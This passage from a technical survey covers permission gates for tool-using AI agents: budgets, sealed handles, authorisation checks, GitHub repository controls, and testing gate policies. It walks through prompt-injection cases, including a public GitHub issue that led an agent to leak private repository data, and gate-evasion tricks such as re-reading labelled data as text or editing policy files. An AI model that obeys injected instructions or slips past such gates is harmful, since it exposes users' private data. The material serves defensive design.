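Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the legitimate tasks. The tasks focus on unsafe combinations of calls, so the first column doesn't estimate how often ordinary work leaks data. Most of the forbidden transfers that still succeeded were cases where the proxy couldn't follow the data, such as when an agent wrote a script to run later or passed data between shell commands.

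The high completion rates also depend on the choice of tasks. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of legitimate scenarios. Resetting the context budget at the start of each task reduced this to 20%. That reset is safe only if the harness also clears the model's context. Otherwise the bank details would remain in the context, and the budget would no longer restrict them.

The results also depend on accurate manifests. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts but only 27.3% with naive ones. A dishonest tool server can also defeat ChainCaps by hiding an effect. If the chat supplier's manifest omitted the `also_send_to` argument, which copies a message to a second channel, ChainCaps would check only the first channel. Jiang and colleagues assume trusted manifests and recommend reviewing or sandboxing servers that might be hostile.

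### Sealed handles

A gate can also keep sensitive data away from the model. Liu's central runtime, HCP, does this by giving the agent a handle, such as `h-17`, in place of the data. To move the data, the agent sends the runtime a request to transfer the contents of `h-17` to a destination. The runtime checks that the agent owns the handle, that the handle hasn't expired, and that the destination may receive this type of data. Liu calls this an explicit pipe.

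Explicit pipes protect little if the agent can read the data instead. In one of Liu's tests, the runtime blocked a script from piping personal data to a destination that didn't accept it. The agent's script then read the same data as text and supplied it as an ordinary argument, and the write succeeded because the text no longer had a label. The gateway-and-service design behaved the same way. Liu therefore added sealed reads, in which a classified source returns only a handle, not its text.

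With a sealed read of ticket 398, the agent receives the identifier `h-17` instead of the ticket's text and can still announce the fix. If it types `h-17` into the announcement, readers see only a meaningless identifier. But without the text, the agent can't use the ticket to diagnose the rounding error. Sealed reads can also block harmless requests from people. In Liu's test, they blocked the direct display of a classified note even when displaying it was legitimate.

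### Tests on real MCP servers

Liu compared these methods in 132 conditions, using ChainCaps's own servers and Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser. The tests ran on an isolated network with scripted calls, so no model chose what to do. The main outcomes were as follows:

| Workflow | Permission check on each call | Session budget or ChainCaps | Explicit pipes or sealed reads |
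|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret to a file or web address that shouldn't receive it | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret that the caller already knows as text | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
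| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The permission checks refused no legitimate workflow in this test, but they let secrets reach any destination the agent had permission to use. The session budget and ChainCaps stopped those leaks by blocking every outside message after a sensitive read, whatever it contained, so they also refused unrelated notes. Both refused the permitted private copy too, because the test policy didn't treat any destination as private. ChainCaps can limit a destination to one folder, so a more precise policy might have allowed that copy.

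An earlier test gave a similar result. Liu added ChainCaps's core to the gateway-and-service design and reran the 25 legitimate workflows. The combination blocked a transfer of personal data that the original design had allowed. It also refused one harmless workflow that sends a partner a meeting summary after an unrelated calendar read.

Handles did best in the table partly because these workflows only moved data and didn't require the model to understand the secret. The company could use a sealed handle to move a bank statement into the payment system, but an agent diagnosing a fault from ticket 398 must read the ticket. For that work, the company has to restrict the agent's later messages or have someone remove the bank details first.

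The row on labels applies to every method. If nobody marks ticket 398 as confidential, they all treat the bank details as ordinary text.

### Authorisation drift

A sequence of calls can also exceed what the user asked for without leaking anything. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find free meeting times using only a calendar. The agent reads the calendar, searches the user's email for background, infers that two meetings conflict and sends a message to reschedule one. It has standing permission to use all three tools, but the user authorised only the calendar search. Zhang, Lee and colleagues use the term "authorisation drift" for cases like this, where the tools' permissions allow each call but the sequence exceeds the authority the user gave for the task.

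Their consistency check, published in September 2026, starts each session with a grant for the task. Before a call runs, it goes through these steps:

1. It describes the call using the grant, the tool's manifest and the actual arguments. The model's explanation doesn't count as evidence.
2. It confirms that the grant covers every resource in the call, or that the resource comes from the verified output of an earlier accepted call.
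3. It finds the accepted call whose output the new one uses, and looks up the authority that remained after that call.
4. It allows the new call only if its action, resource, purpose and other conditions fall within that authority.

Each accepted call can narrow the next call's authority but never widen it. A blocked call leaves no record that a later call could use as support.

Suppose the grant covers ticket 412, the billing code and the announcement. When the agent tries to open ticket 398, the check blocks it, because a mention in a comment doesn't authorise access. The bank details never reach the agent, so it can't post them. But the agent also misses a useful clue until someone extends the grant.

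If the grant did include ticket 398 and `#all-staff`, the check could allow the agent to read the ticket and post its contents. The check compares each call with the task's authority but, unlike ChainCaps, doesn't track which destinations a piece of text may reach. A condition in the grant might prevent the leak, but someone would have to write it.

On 1,248 constructed workflows, the check blocked all 1,008 that it should have. The strongest simpler method, which combined a list of permitted tools with a history of the resources used, failed to block 509 of them. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same rules that the check enforces, so the result mainly shows that the software implements those rules.

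A test on 300 workflows written by a language model is more independent, because the model wasn't given the rules. The check blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached, or 92.8%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest simpler method. It blocked no permitted steps in this test, but Zhang and colleagues left out steps whose correct answer depended on ambiguous language. Most of the forbidden steps it missed involved earlier notes or outputs with no evidence of trust in the recorded workflow.

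A known problem with the check is that it can reject a harmless summary of two reports that the agent was separately authorised to read, because it requires all of a call's inputs to come from one earlier accepted call. ChainCaps can handle such a summary by intersecting the two budgets. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparable rule for combining authority to future work.

### Full information-flow control

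Information-flow control follows data from its sources through each step of a computation and restricts where the results may go. ChainCaps and Tether do part of this, but they still let the model choose each step after reading untrusted text. According to Liu, CaMeL, a 2025 system, works out the sequence of steps and the movement of data from the user's trusted request, so text retrieved later can't change the program. CaMeL also attaches capabilities to values to restrict where they can go. Fides, also from 2025, tracks confidentiality and integrity labels within the agent's planner and enforces its rules with ordinary code.

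In a system like CaMeL, the program would treat the stranger's comment on ticket 412 as data, so the comment couldn't add a step that posts the configuration file. The program also couldn't open ticket 398 just because a comment mentioned it, unless the original plan allowed for that. This design suits requests that specify the steps in advance, but Ines asked the agent only to fix a ticket and announce the result, and much of that work depends on what the agent finds.

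Liu didn't run CaMeL or Fides, so his results don't show how either compares with handles or session budgets. Jiang and colleagues compared ChainCaps with a simplified version of Fides on recorded runs. With GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attack runs and the simplified Fides blocked 16.1%. This test compares using one label per value with using a set of destinations, and doesn't measure the complete Fides system.

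None of the gates tested here precisely tracks information that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose an agent posts a status note every evening, and the gate blocks posts after the agent reads something confidential. If the note doesn't appear, colleagues may guess that the agent has opened a confidential ticket, even though it shared none of the ticket's text. Jiang and colleagues exclude such implicit flows from ChainCaps's guarantee. Sistla and colleagues say that Tether can't control them precisely because that would require comparing many possible runs.

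Tracking how data moves also doesn't establish that a permitted change is correct. An agent with permission to edit the tax-rounding file could make every invoice overcharge by a cent without moving a secret out of the repository or an untrusted value into it. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with a model that judges the content of such changes, but the protection would then depend on that model's accuracy.

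## One gate over several code repositories

The maintenance agent works in two repositories, but a software company may have hundreds. Repositories are harder to gate than channels or tickets, partly because one credential often opens every repository. GitHub, which hosts repositories, lets users create personal access tokens that allow software to act as the user. A broad token covers every repository the user can open.

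Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes how thieves used such tokens in October. Their software found every repository that each stolen token could open and planted an automated job there to collect secrets. Researchers at the security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. GitHub holds suspicious jobs until a collaborator approves them in public repositories, but not in private ones. An agent with a broad token has the same access, and a stranger may be able to steer it without stealing the token.

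Text in one repository can affect what an agent does in another. An agent that starts in the public documentation repository reads its issues, which are reports anyone can post, and may also read an instruction file for coding agents. All of that text is still in the model's context when the agent opens the billing repository.

Forks and renames also make it hard to tell which repository a call concerns. A fork is a copy of a repository under another owner. If a contractor forks the documentation repository, the copy usually has the same name but different members, so a rule for `docs` that omits the owner matches both. When the company renames `company/billing` to `company/invoicing`, GitHub redirects the old name until someone creates a new repository called `company/billing`. A ban on changing `company/billing` would then apply to the new repository instead of the invoicing code. The gate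 should resolve each name to the repository's permanent GitHub identifier, as it does with channel aliases. It also has to check who can read the repository now, because an owner can make a private repository public without changing its identifier.

### The GitHub MCP case of 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how these problems combine. The case is now history, since GitHub has changed the server involved and newer models have replaced the one in the test. Invariant Labs, a security company, used demonstration repositories and went through these steps:

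1. A user connected Claude Desktop, a chat application, to GitHub's official MCP server. The user's account owned one public repository and several private ones.
2. An attacker posted an issue in the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it.
3. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
4. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the issue and fetched data from the private repositories. It then put the data in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository.

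Anyone could read the pull request, which disclosed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the names of private repositories. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked through the user's account, so the agent could read whatever the user could. The attack therefore didn't need a bug in the server. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

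This was one demonstration by a company that sells software against such attacks, so it shows that the leak was possible but not how often such attacks would succeed. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits each session to one repository by refusing any call whose owner or repository name differs from those in an earlier call. The rule would have stopped this leak, because the agent had to move from the public repository to a private one. But it would also stop the maintenance agent from reading the billing code it needs to correct the documentation.

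### What GitHub has changed since

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted version of the server scans tool calls in public repositories for secrets and blocks any call that contains one, unless the user chooses to proceed. The scan is meant to catch tokens, keys and other credentials, so it would probably miss a salary mentioned in an ordinary sentence.

Two more changes followed in December. According to GitHub (2025), the server now removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before the model reads them, but it leaves visible instructions in place. An optional lockdown mode withholds from the agent any text in public repositories written by people without push access, the right to change the code. It would probably have kept the 2025 attacker's issue from the agent, but it would also withhold customers' genuine bug reports.

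Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tried the mode on two issues in a public repository where the tester wasn't a collaborator. The server refused both, although the tester expected one issue's author to have push access. The error messages show that the tester's token couldn't look up either author's permissions, so the mode failed closed. This is safe but makes the mode a poor fit for reading other people's projects.

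In January 2026, GitHub (2026) began hiding tools that an older type of personal token lacks permission to use. With newer, fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool and GitHub checks permissions when the agent calls one. Neither arrangement would have stopped the 2025 attack if the token covered the private repositories.

In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed a way to cause a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs coding agents as automated jobs. In a test, they got a workflow to copy text from a private repository into a public comment, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The workflow could do this because it had permission to read the organisation's other repositories and to post comments.

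### Limiting the token, the merge and the writer

A company can limit the agent's credential, the changes that enter important branches, or the agent's ability to write at all.

Short-lived credentials for named repositories limit what the agent can reach. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes tokens that can only read the contents of one repository and expire after an hour. Buildkite's "agents" are programs that run builds, but an AI agent could use the same kind of token. If the maintenance agent had such a token for the documentation repository, an instruction in an issue could not make it read the billing code with that token.

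GitHub's advice mostly agrees. GitHub's *MultiRepoOps* recommends app tokens over personal ones and says to limit each token to its target repositories, but it also suggests that newcomers start with a personal token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that workflows can run on a built-in token, which covers only the workflow's own repository. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, reading another private repository still takes an additional credential, and by default the agent may read everything that credential opens. If an engineer adds a broad token to give the agent access to one more repository, the agent can also read every other repository the token covers, unless the engineer sets a list of allowed repositories.

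On GitHub, an organisation's owners can set rules that require pull requests, approvals and passing tests before changes enter the main branches of many repositories. A repository's administrators can add stricter rules but can't remove the organisation's. These rules are designed for approvals that come from people. If the agent uses Ines's token, GitHub records any review it submits as hers, so the agent could approve a colleague's change. The agent therefore needs its own identity, without the right to approve.

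The third method separates a read-only agent from the job that writes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describe how Agentic Workflows does this:

1. The agent runs in a container without any credentials and reads GitHub through a read-only server.
2. It submits each proposed change as a request, which the system stores.
3. After the agent exits, fixed checks remove operations that the workflow's author didn't allow, limit how many remain, and strip secrets and other unwanted content.
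4. A separate job with write permission carries out the remaining requests.

A hijacked agent therefore can't push code itself, and it has stopped running by the time the checks examine its requests. But the checks look for known patterns, so they may miss private information written in ordinary prose. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) adds that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs.

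GitHub's default settings also let the agent request one new issue when the author lists no permitted writes, unless the author turns this off. In a public repository, one issue is enough to publish private data.

The three methods would have had different effects on the 2025 case:

| Method | What it limits | Would it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| A token for the public repository only | What the agent can read and change | Yes, because the agent couldn't have read the private data |
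| Organisation-wide merge rules | What enters protected branches | No, because opening the pull request made the data public |
| A read-only agent with a separate writer | Which changes the agent can make, and how many | Only if the workflow didn't allow pull requests or the checks recognised the private text |

The company can also filter what the agent reads. GitHub's filter for Agentic Workflows sorts content by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether someone has merged it. In public repositories, the agent by default receives only content from owners, members, collaborators and other trusted sources, and anything already merged. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* states that the filter can narrow the access a token gives but never widen it.

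The filter is off by default in private repositories. Even when it is on, it treats everything there as approved. If the company automatically copied customers' comments from the ticket tracker into issues in the billing repository, the stranger's comment on ticket 412 would count as approved text.

### Where the policy should live

A team can keep the agent's policy in a file in its own repository. The file changes together with the code, and the people who know which folders are sensitive can edit it. Agentic Workflows does this and puts the permissions at the top of the file that describes the agent's task.

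However, an agent with write access to the repository can edit the policy file too. The risk depends on which copy the gate reads. If it reads the copy in the agent's working folder, a change can take effect before anyone reviews it. Changes to the copy on the protected main branch have to pass review first, though a busy reviewer may overlook one altered line among forty files. The company can require the security team's approval for changes to policy files, or block the agent from changing them at all.

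The agent can't change central settings, but these settings go out of date when teams create repositories. If the online shop's team creates a repository on Monday and the security team adds it to the list on Thursday, the agent can't work there for three days, and engineers may be tempted to give it their own tokens. GitHub's settings also accept patterns such as `company/shop-*`, which would include the new repository at once. But anyone who can create or rename a repository could then change what the agent can access.

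A company can combine a central policy with a policy file in each repository if the file can only narrow the central policy. If *C* is the set of calls that the central policy allows and *R* is the set that the repository's file allows, the gate permits only *C* ∩ *R*. An agent that deletes every restriction in the file still can't make calls outside *C*. The central team can then write broad limits that seldom change, such as a ban on merging without review, and leave the details to each repository.

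### Which settings take precedence

Claude Code combines the two levels differently. It reads a shared settings file from the repository, but the organisation's managed settings take precedence. Permission rules from all levels are combined, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at another. A repository file therefore can't undo a managed ban on reading a secrets folder, but it can allow a command that the managed rules don't mention, so the resulting permissions can be wider than *C* ∩ *R*. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the managed ones.

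Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also reads a settings file from the repository, but only after the user has marked the project as trusted. The file then overrides the user's general settings. An organisation can set requirements that neither the file nor the user can override, for example to rule out the mode that runs commands without a sandbox. Codex also has managed defaults, but users can change these during a session, so administrators can't use them to enforce a ban.

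For its content filter, Agentic Workflows merges the organisation's lists with a workflow's. If the organisation blocks one author and a workflow blocks another, the filter blocks both. It merges the lists of trusted authors in the same way, so a workflow can add a trusted author the security team doesn't know. The security team can overrule this by blocking that author, because blocking always takes priority over trust.

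| Product | What a repository's file can add | What it can't override |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permissions that managed rules don't mention, unless administrators turn this off | Managed settings, including denials |
| Codex | Settings within the organisation's requirements, once the user trusts the project | The organisation's requirements |
| Agentic Workflows (content filter) | Blocked and trusted authors | The organisation's blocked authors |

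The central settings take precedence over a repository's file only where they have loaded. As with the firewall, the company should test this after every update, by trying a harmless command that the central settings forbid and the repository's file permits.

### A library and its two callers

Suppose the company moves its tax-rounding code into a library in repository A. The billing system in repository B and the online shop in repository C both call the library. To fix the rounding error, the agent has to add a customer's country to the function's inputs, so B and C have to change as well. A different team owns each repository.

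| Step | Permission needed | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Find every call to the function | Read, for both Ines and the agent | A, B and C |
| Propose the changes | Create branches and pull requests, for the writing job | A, B and C |
| Approve the changes | Review, for an engineer on the owning team | Each team's own |
| Merge | Write to the main branch, for a merge job, after approval | A, then B and C |
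| Reverse a merge | Propose, approve and merge again | Any that have already merged |

A missing read permission can make the agent overlook a repository without any visible refusal. If the agent's token doesn't cover C, a code search may return no results from C, and the agent will plan changes for A and B only. The company should therefore get the list of callers from its build system, not from the agent's search.

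Suppose A and B merge, and the shop's team then rejects the change to C because it would alter prices already quoted to customers. If C uses a fixed version of the library, it keeps working but still has the rounding error. If it always uses the latest version, its next build fails, or the shop breaks when it calls the function without passing a country.

Reversing only A would break B, which now supplies the country. The merge job has to reverse B and then A, and each reversal is a new change that needs approval. If the policy permits only the forward changes, the agent can't restore the old state. Reversing the changes also can't recall the invoices that the billing system sent in the meantime.

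A more cautious approach is to add the new function to A and keep the old one. B and C can switch when their teams are ready, and the library's team removes the old function once nothing uses it. If the change to C is refused, nothing breaks. But the library's team has to maintain both functions, and the shop keeps rounding incorrectly until it switches.

### Checking the whole plan first

If the gate checks only one call at a time, it can allow the merge in A before anyone has asked C's owners. Late refusals become more likely as the number of repositories grows. If each repository has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is

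1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% for three repositories, and

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% for twenty.

The company can reduce the risk by checking the whole plan before merging anything:

1. The writing job opens draft pull requests in A, B and C.
2. The gate resolves each repository to its permanent identifier and checks that the policy would permit every merge, as well as every reversal.
3. The build system tests B and C against the proposed version of A.
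4. Each owning team approves an exact version of its change.
5. The merge job merges A, then B and C. The gate refuses any version that differs from the approved one.

In the example, the shop's team would have objected at step 4, while A still had its old code.

Agentic Workflows provides some of these steps. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, one run can open several pull requests, each with its own branch and a draft by default. A staged mode previews operations without carrying them out. For Jira, a ticket tracker, the preview doesn't need credentials, so a successful preview doesn't prove that the real operation would be permitted.

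The agent can also make one operation depend on another. If the earlier operation fails, the system skips the later one but doesn't reverse operations that have already succeeded. A successful request to create a pull request shows only that the pull request exists, not that anyone has approved it. Dependencies apply only within one processing pass, so they can't make the merge in A wait two days for the shop's team.

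Even a complete check can't guarantee that all three merges will succeed. After the approvals, another engineer may merge a conflicting change into C, an administrator may revoke the merge job's access, or GitHub may fail between the second merge and the third. The company could block all other changes to the three repositories during the merges, but a stalled merge would then hold up three teams.

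If all the code were in one repository, a single commit could change the library and both callers. But a GitHub token that can read a repository's contents can read every folder in it, so the company could no longer use repository tokens to stop an agent working on the shop from reading the billing code.

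## Testing the gate's policy and decisions

Engineers can test much of a gate without running a language model. They write the proposed calls by hand, send them to the gate and compare its decisions with the ones they expected. These tests don't show how often an agent would propose a forbidden call, but they are quick enough to repeat after every change to the policy.

### A table of required decisions

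The cheapest test is a table of who may do what. Suppose the maintenance agent works for Ines, for Tom and as a nightly job with no user, and the gate treats these as three callers. The agent has 12 repository tools and five repositories: documentation, billing, the tax library, the online shop and payroll. One cell for each combination makes 3 × 12 × 5 = 180 cells, and each cell contains the decision the company requires. A few of them might be:

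| Agent working for | Tool | Repository | Required decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | `read_file` | Billing | Allow |
| Tom | `read_file` | Billing | Refuse |
| Tom | `search_code` | Billing | Refuse |
| Ines | `approve_change` | Billing | Refuse |
| Nobody (nightly job) | `read_file` | Documentation | Allow |

A script can send all 180 calls in seconds and find permissions that nobody meant to give or that somebody forgot. The third row is easy to overlook, because a company that blocks `read_file` for Tom may forget that `search_code` also shows him lines of the billing code.

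The teams that own the repositories should fill in the table. If an engineer copies the decisions from the policy, any mistake in the policy will be in the table too, and the test will pass.

Each cell tests only one set of arguments, so a numerical limit needs extra tests below, at and above it. AWS's sample refund rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500, an error that tests at $499 and $501 would miss.

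A table written by people can also omit a dangerous call that they didn't think of. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) generates such calls automatically from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. For each task, Ajar follows the correct sequence of calls and, before each one, tests the gate on several possible next calls. Some are necessary for the task. Others use the right tool with the wrong account, leave out an argument or use a tool that the task never needs.

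Testing the gate directly finds open permissions that an ordinary attack test can miss. If a model ignores an injected instruction, it never proposes the attacker's call, so the attack fails even if the gate would have allowed the call.

Ajar weights each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Its leakage score is

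leakage = weight of the unnecessary calls that the gate allows ÷ weight of all the unnecessary calls offered.

Suppose Ajar offers three unnecessary calls during ticket 412: reading an unrelated ticket (weight 1), reassigning a colleague's ticket (3) and refunding the stranger (27). A gate that allows the first two has a leakage of 4/31, or 13%. A gate that allows only the refund makes fewer mistakes but has a leakage of 27/31, or 87%.

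A gate that refused everything would have no leakage, so Ajar also reports the share of necessary calls that the gate allows. Two of the five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested had almost the same leakage, but the share of legitimate tasks they completed differed by 37 percentage points. Ajar's standard is stricter than most company policies, since it counts a harmless balance check as excessive if the task didn't need one.

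Before changing a policy, the company can also replay old calls. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a gate that can evaluate recorded actions under a new policy without running the agent again. Replay shows which past calls a stricter rule would have blocked and which refused calls a looser rule would have allowed. Liu used replay to check whether strict gates had refused writes only because of formatting. Accepting other date formats, city names, capitals and spacing changed none of 241 refusals. When Liu instead approved the first refused write in each run, four attacks reached their goal. One of Liu's test cases also showed that ignoring capitals can make a gate confuse two different recipients.

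### Every entry point, and an unreachable policy engine

The gate should make the same decision about a request whichever way it arrives. To test this, the company can send each of the 180 calls through the main agent, a sub-agent and a scheduled job, for 540 requests in total, and look for calls that get different decisions.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) does this more thoroughly. It covers 12 kinds of effect across five interfaces (graphical, command line, API, script and MCP), for a total of 60 routes. The system translates each request into a description of its effect, then applies the policy to that description. The tests check for errors in the translation. For example, a command-line tool might save to the main branch by default while the MCP tool saves to a draft branch. A gate that doesn't account for this default would treat the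 two requests as equivalent and let the agent change released code.

Because defaults can differ, Zhu and Wang also tie each permission to one route. If an agent obtains permission through the graphical interface and then tries to use it on the command line, the system cancels the permission and checks the command from scratch.

The tests rejected all 24 deliberately faulty versions of the route coverage and all 720 of the translation. But the tests cover only registered routes, so the company still needs a measurement like guardscope's to find routes that nobody has listed.

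The next test is for failing closed. It has four steps:

1. Send a harmless call that the policy permits, and confirm that it works.
2. Stop the policy engine and send the same call.
3. Confirm that the gate refuses it and that the tool's own records show no effect.
4. Restart the engine and confirm that the call works again.

The policy must permit the call, because otherwise a refusal wouldn't show how the gate handles the outage. The required refusals in the 180-cell table don't help here for the same reason. A gate that fails closed refuses every call when the engine is down, so it passes all of those tests.

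The company should also try other faults, since different code may handle each one. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that blocks a coding agent's prompt if the classifier doesn't answer in time, the service returns an error, or the answer is malformed or contains an unknown decision. *Faramesh* adds another fault, a broken connection between the agent and the gate. The company should test late answers separately. If the gate gives up after one second and "allow" arrives a moment later, the call must not run.

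Faults in the test program can also look like successful refusals. Liu therefore records an unexpected crash or timeout during an attack as inconclusive rather than as prevention.

### Analysing a policy without running it

Static analysis examines a policy's rules without sending any requests. Its simplest form catches rules that can't work. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds and compares the names in each rule with the tools' published schemas. The check found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules from an airline policy and 7 of 53 from a retail policy. Nine rules tested an argument that the tool didn't accept, so each would have blocked its tool permanently.

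AgentCap's analyser finds conflicts between rules that are each valid alone. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on a customer-service policy with eight permissions. The policy prohibits an agent from holding both permissions in any of six pairs, out of 28 possible pairs. The analyser found that no agent could ever obtain the permission `delete_customer`, because its prerequisite conflicted with a rule about forbidden combinations.

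The company could easily create the same conflict. Suppose its refund permission requires the agent to also have permission to read invoices, and someone later adds a rule that no agent may hold both permissions. AgentCap would then refuse every refund. Each refusal in the log would look correct, so the company might not notice until customers complained.

After Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in their banking policy, the analyser checked all 55 pairs of the policy's 11 permissions and confirmed that an agent could complete all six declared workflows.

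The analyser relies on the labels the policy's author supplies. In AgentCap's live tests, some of the attacks that still succeeded used an argument the policy didn't protect or a value from a field it didn't label. The analyser doesn't flag such gaps, though Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao suggest extending it to do so.

Cedar, the language of the maintenance agent's example policy, allows a more general analysis. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare an old policy with a new one. The company could use it to check the ban on external posts:

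1. An engineer writes the requirement as a second policy, *Q*, which allows everything except posts to external channels.
2. The solver searches for a request that the real policy, *P*, allows and *Q* refuses.
3. If no such request exists, then *A*(*P*) ⊆ *A*(*Q*), where *A* again stands for the set of permitted calls, and *P* meets the requirement. If one exists, it is an example of the mistake.

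This result covers every request that the policy's vocabulary can express, whereas a table tests only a finite list. The same method can compare two versions of a rule. If one version says "at most 500" and the other says "below 500", the solver would find that they differ at exactly 500, even if nobody had thought to test that amount. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, reports that each question about its example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average, so a thousand questions of that size would take about 75 seconds.

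The analysis can also find rules that never take effect, according to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). If someone added a rule letting the support team post in external channels through the agent, Rule 4 of the example policy would always override it. The analysis would reveal the contradiction before Tom encountered it.

However, the solver can't determine whether a valid policy is the one the company wanted. It also can't detect that an administrator has labelled the partners' channel wrongly, because it has no access to the company's records and considers both requests in which the channel is external and requests in which it is internal. It doesn't check the code that translates a tool call into a Cedar request either. Tests based on the 180-cell table cover that code if they send real tool calls.

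A proof about a policy also assumes that the policy engine follows the language's rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Cedar's developers checked this. They wrote a readable model of Cedar and proved properties of it. They then ran the model and the production code on the same randomly generated inputs and compared the results. Both the proofs and the comparison exposed subtle bugs before release.

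### ScopeGate's 48 attack variants

Some mistakes appear only when the gate receives strange input. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate, the gate that applies five fixed checks to each call, with 48 variants of calls that it should refuse. They fall into these groups:

| Variant | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Altered text | An account number with an invisible character or a look-alike letter |
| Wrong type | A list of accounts where the gate expects one |
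| Altered tool name | `issue_refunds` instead of `issue_refund` |
| Unusual amount | Infinity, or "not a number" |
| Missing idempotency key | A refund without the trusted identifier that prevents repeats |

ScopeGate now refuses all 48 requests in the suite, but an early version allowed one. That failure exposed a flaw in the money rule, which accepted "not a number" as an amount. Analyzing the policy wouldn't have found the flaw, because the policy's ceiling was correct and the fault was in the code that compared the amount with it. A table of test cases with only ordinary refunds would have missed it too.

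Even without any failures, 48 tests can't establish that the failure rate is zero. Suppose someone had drawn 48 attacks independently and at random from all the attacks that ScopeGate might face, and let *q* be the share of those attacks that it would allow. The chance that it refuses all 48 is (1 − *q*)⁴⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)⁴⁸ = 0.05

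*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

A random sample with no failures would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester would need 299 attacks without a failure.

But the 48 variants aren't a random sample, so the 6% bound doesn't apply to ScopeGate. Mellafe Zuvic wrote them to probe particular weaknesses, and many test the same check. An invisible character and a look-alike letter both fail the comparison with the permitted list, so the second test adds little to the first. He also fixed the money rule after the suite exposed a flaw in it, so a clean result on the same suite is weaker evidence than one on new attacks.

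Attackers search for one call that works and then repeat it, so their choices aren't random either. No group in the suite includes an unconstrained extra argument like the chat tool's `also_send_to`, which ScopeGate would allow every time.

A second test was closer to how a real attacker works. A language model, GLM-5.2, received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal and tried again. Over 40 rounds it proposed 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Each attempt depended on the earlier ones, so the formula doesn't fit this test either. Mellafe Zuvic cautions that both results hold only for these variants and this attacker.

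### Removing checks on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would catch a broken gate. An engineer deliberately removes or changes one of the gate's checks and reruns the tests. At least one test should fail. If they all pass, the suite doesn't test that check. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) applies the method to a checker's own code and cites earlier work by Martin and Xie that applied it to access-control policies.

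Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, apply mutation testing to whole agent systems. They created 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows, some of which silently lacked a restriction on a tool. They ran each test three times with real agents and took the majority result. The evaluation needed 29,601 agent runs. A gate with fixed rules needs only one run per test, so the company can run its tests on many deliberately broken versions of its policy.

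Suppose an engineer deletes Rule 4, the ban on external posts, and repeats the request to post the configuration file in the partners' channel. The gate still refuses because no rule permits the post, so the test passes even though the ban is missing. To test Rule 4 itself, the engineer has to take a test copy of the policy, add a temporary rule that permits posts in every channel, and confirm that the gate still refuses the post to the partners' channel.

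Liu found the same effect after removing 16 checks, one at a time, from copies of HCP, the central runtime. Each copy faced the same 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows as the original, which had stopped every attack. Liu also wrote targeted tests that isolate individual checks. These are eight of the 16 results:

| Removed check | Additional attacks that succeeded | Targeted tests that changed |
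|---|---|---|
| The call matches an active grant | 6 | 10 |
| The caller owns the data handle | 2 | 1 |
| The data handle is still valid | 1 | 2 |
| An approval works only once | 1 | 1 |
| The check uses the resource the tool will actually use | 0 | 1 |
| The approval request hasn't expired | 0 | 1 |
| Some actions need approval | 0 | 1 |
| The system keeps an audit record | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 removals let at least one more attack succeed, and removing grant matching did the most damage. The other seven didn't change the number of successful attacks, but six of them changed the result of a targeted test. The seventh removed the audit record, which documents decisions but doesn't block anything.

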